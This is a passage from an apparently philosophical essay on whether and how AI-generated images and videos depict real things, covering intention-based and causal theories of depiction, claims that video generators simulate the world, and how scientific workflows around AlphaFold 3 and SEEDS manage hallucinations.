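Pierini (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and depiction* that people who make deepfakes have a similar degree of control to people who make drawings, so a deepfake, like a drawing, depicts its subject only if its creator intends it to. Pierini extends the argument to images like those OpenAI's DALL-E produces. On this view, the street scene depicts Baker Street because the person who asked for it meant it to. It conveys information much as a statement does, and viewers have to rely on assumptions about what that person wanted to communicate. The danger is that viewers can't be sure whether to treat a photorealistic picture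 as a photograph or as a drawing, and someone who mistakes the scene for a photograph will believe the van was really there.

A prompt gives much less control over a picture than a brush does, but people can also choose among the results. A comment quoted in Magnus's *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022) compares the prompter to a fashion photographer, who asks a human model for a certain look and then picks the picture that shows it.

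Newall imagined something similar for photographs, in a society where photographers take pictures at random and file them by what people can see in them. When they want to depict something, they choose a suitable photograph and title it accordingly. Newall argued that this would waste what photographs do best, recording what was in front of the camera. A generated picture isn't such a record, so little is lost if the person who selects and titles it decides what it depicts.

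Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, argues that synthetic images are strong counterexamples to the intentional standard. Masotti considers dropping intention from the theory, giving it a different role, or denying that synthetic images depict anything, and concludes that none of these responses is satisfactory.

Suppose a program generates a thousand pictures from a list of street names and posts them on a travel site, each captioned with its street's name. Nobody had Baker Street in mind or looked at its picture. Yet a visitor who takes the picture captioned "Baker Street" to be of Baker Street doesn't seem to have misunderstood it. Someone who thinks depiction depends on intention could reply that the programmer had a general intention that each picture show the street in its caption. Robert Hopkins argued similarly about accidental photographs, saying that the camera's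 designer intends it to depict whatever it points at. Newall replied that people would understand such photographs the same way even if designers had intended something else.

The general plan seems enough to explain the caption, but it can't explain details that nobody asked for. Suppose a passerby in the picture has the face of a real actor whose photographs were in the training data. Many people would say the picture shows the actor, although neither the programmer nor anyone else intended that.

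A theory that doesn't require intention accounts for the actor more easily, but it counts too many things as depicted. If a picture depicts whatever viewers can recognize in it, then the scene also depicts any street in Melbourne that happens to look the same, and the Pontormo depicts the viewer's friend. Requiring a causal link would exclude the Melbourne street if the training data included no photograph of it. But the data included photographs of thousands of other streets, and all of them influenced the generator a little. If one shopfront looks most like a shop in Leeds, a causal theory has no obvious way to decide whether the picture shows Leeds, London or both.

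Denying that synthetic images depict anything avoids all these cases, but it also implies that a sexualized deepfake isn't a picture of the person whose face it shows. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner found consent violations in deepfakes of this kind made with xAI's Grok. The most natural description of the wrong is that the makers created sexual pictures of someone without consent, though someone who denies depiction could still say that they wrongly used the person's likeness. Masotti also finds that denying depiction has counterintuitive consequences for ethical practice.

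The intentional standard holds up reasonably well against these cases when a person asks for Baker Street, looks at the result and presents it as Baker Street. It holds up less well when nobody does so, and perhaps one standard can't cover both situations, just as Newall thinks one standard can't cover both paintings and photographs. Whichever standard applies, a picture can depict Baker Street and still be wrong about most of what is there.

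That risk is greatest where viewers expect an image to be a record of the world. According to Wu and colleagues, Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions spread from its mapping interface.

### Whether learned representations refer to anything

Some theorists of digital images doubt that the representations inside a generator stand for the world at all. A photograph of a chair records light from one chair at one moment, but on this view the numbers that encode "chair" in a model get their meaning from their distances to the numbers for "table", "stool" and everything else. Because the model uses these numbers to produce images, these theorists think it is a mistake to ask how accurately the numbers refer to a world. Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, similarly argues that generated images look concrete but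 are fundamentally abstract, because they come from mathematical relations between texts and images.

The probing experiments give reason to doubt the general form of this view. Zhan and colleagues could decode measured depth in real photographs from Stable Diffusion's activations, so the activations have at least a systematic relation to real scenes. The activations also get their meaning from their relations to each other, but that doesn't prevent them from depicting the world. A map can depict Crete even though the position of one dot on it means little without the other dots.

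The reply is weaker for generated pictures. Zhan and colleagues started from photographs, so the activations could carry information about the scene photographed. When the same network starts from noise, there is no such scene, and a depth probe can only predict the apparent depth in the finished picture. A map of an invented island can be as orderly as a map of Crete. Decodable structure helps explain why generated pictures are coherent, but it doesn't connect them with a particular place.

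### Claims to simulate the world

Makers of video generators often claim that their models reproduce how the world behaves. In 2024, OpenAI wrote on its *Sora* page that it was teaching AI to "understand and simulate the physical world in motion". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* also quotes OpenAI's suggestion that larger video models were a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

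OpenAI also reported that Sora didn't model breaking glass correctly, that food didn't always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes a demonstration with two pirate ships in a cup, in which the cup's rim leaves the frame and later rises out of the waves. The claim about simulators was thus a forecast, and OpenAI published evidence that Sora wasn't a simulator yet.

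Runway's *Universal World Simulator* (2025) is less cautious, stating that video models "trained at sufficient scale become world models" because a model can't predict the next frame without learning how the world works. It calls such models "learned approximators of physics". In January 2026, Runway presented robot training as one use of its first family of world models, GWM-1.

Runway's argument doesn't work as it stands, because accurate prediction of familiar motion doesn't guarantee correct answers to new questions or in new situations, as the orbit model and Kang and colleagues' video generators show. "Approximator" is also a weak term, since even a program that always predicts no movement is a perfect approximator of a parked car.

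*Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a NeurIPS abstract about Google DeepMind's interactive model, describes "fully interactive simulations of worlds". Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second, stays consistent for minutes, and lets users change the scene by typing, which the abstract presents as a way to "model counterfactuals". But a counterfactual usually concerns a real situation, such as whether a particular cyclist on Baker Street would have stopped in time if the road had been dry. To answer that, a simulator has to start from the cyclist's actual speed and distance and correctly calculate the effect of the change in friction. Typing "dry road" into an invented scene only produces another invented scene, even if it runs smoothly.

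*World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents NVIDIA's Cosmos models as a source of training data for robots and other machines. One of them, Cosmos Transfer 2.5, turns spatial data and the output of conventional simulations into photorealistic video. A conventional simulator can then supply the motion, using equations that engineers can inspect, while the generator supplies the appearance.

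Cosmos 3, from 2026, combines "physical reasoning, world generation, and action generation" in one model, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA says Cosmos can generate rare or dangerous events such as robot collisions.

Generated video is attractive for rare events such as robot collisions, which developers would rather not stage hundreds of times, but the evidence for its accuracy is likely to be weakest there. The training data probably contain few examples, and developers have few recordings to compare the results with. Cosmos 3's score on Physics-IQ is little evidence of how accurately it depicts robot collisions. If robots had fewer accidents after training on generated collisions, that would be good evidence that the videos are useful for those robots, but it wouldn't show that each generated collision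 went as a real one would have.

### When scientists can rely on a generator

Scientists already use generative models to learn about real proteins and real weather. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, explains how this can work even though the models sometimes invent things. Rathkopf defines a hallucination as an output that meets three conditions:

- it misrepresents its target under the usual interpretation of such outputs;
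- the misrepresentation isn't a deliberate simplification;
- the error arises in generation, not from the training data or the input.

This definition compares an output with its target, such as the protein itself, not with the training data. Under a rival definition, an output is a hallucination if it is very improbable given the training data. In small experiments, a filter designed to catch such outputs removed 95 percent of them. Rathkopf objects that an output unlike anything in the data may be an error or a discovery, and that such a filter would discard both.

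The usual interpretation matters because the same picture can mislead or inform depending on how it is read. Rathkopf gives the example of a website of cat pictures generated by a StyleGAN. The pictures are misleading if taken as photographs of individual cats, because those cats don't exist, but someone who knows a model generated them can still learn what cats generally look like. Similarly, the Baker Street scene might be acceptable as an example of how wet London evenings look, even if it would be false as a record of a particular evening.

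Rathkopf argues that refining a generator will never remove all hallucinations. For instance, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, too many for any training set to determine what is true of all of them. So reliability has to come from the workflow around the model.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's diffusion model of molecular structure, sometimes draws a compact fold for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced the problem by adding training examples in which an earlier model had drawn such stretches as extended loops. The system also generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalizes overlapping atoms and favors candidates that leave more of the protein exposed, because shapeless stretches are usually exposed. The system then gives each part of the chosen structure a confidence score. The developers confirmed on proteins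 outside the training set that low scores identify the shapeless regions.

Individual errors matter less in SEEDS, a weather model that generates hundreds of forecasts from a few conventional ones, typically for a total of 512. A generated forecast may be physically impossible. For example, a warm layer of air has to be thicker than a cold one to produce the same drop in pressure, but a forecast could pair a temperature with the wrong thickness. The developers can't rule out such cases. If five of the 512 forecasts wrongly show rain, the predicted chance of rain is off by only about one percentage point, but if 100 share that error, it is off by about 20 points. The method therefore depends on errors being uncommon and not too correlated. The developers also corrected the forecasts for bias and tested the probabilities against weather data they had held back.

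Both workflows rely on what scientists already knew about proteins and the atmosphere. Rathkopf accepts that where such knowledge is missing, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow. Rathkopf also argues that researchers need reasons to trust a generator even if it only suggests hypotheses for experiments to test, because they rely on those reasons to judge which hypotheses deserve testing.

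A team training delivery robots on generated street videos could use a similar workflow. It could discard videos with impossible braking distances, compare the rest with recorded rides, and use them only for speeds it has checked. The team could then say which behavior the videos reproduce and how closely. This kind of test could not confirm that a model simulates "the world", because that claim doesn't specify which behavior should match or how closely.

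### What human-like representation adds

A generator that represents the features people perceive is more likely to produce a picture that looks like a street. This also helps the picture depict Baker Street, at least on Wollheim's account, because viewers have to be able to see Baker Street in it. But representing those features provides no evidence about whether the van was there.

A model's similarity to human perception may even make its mistakes harder to find. The best generators in Fukiage's study, like the human observers, responded very little when two copies of a complicated knot swapped shadows. If a generator is insensitive to the same errors as its viewers, little prevents it from making them, and the viewers' approval is poor evidence that the shadows are right. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people could barely tell synthetic faces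 from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

Accurate details can add to the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that some generators now search the web before drawing, so a picture of a fire that never happened could include the correct street sign and shop logos. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images, which lets a user put the same person or building into a series of invented scenes. Agreement among such pictures is weak evidence that an event happened, because they share a source. Signed records attached to an image file can document how someone made or edited it, but they don't verify the event. To find out whether the fire happened, an editor still has to call the fire brigade or find a witness.
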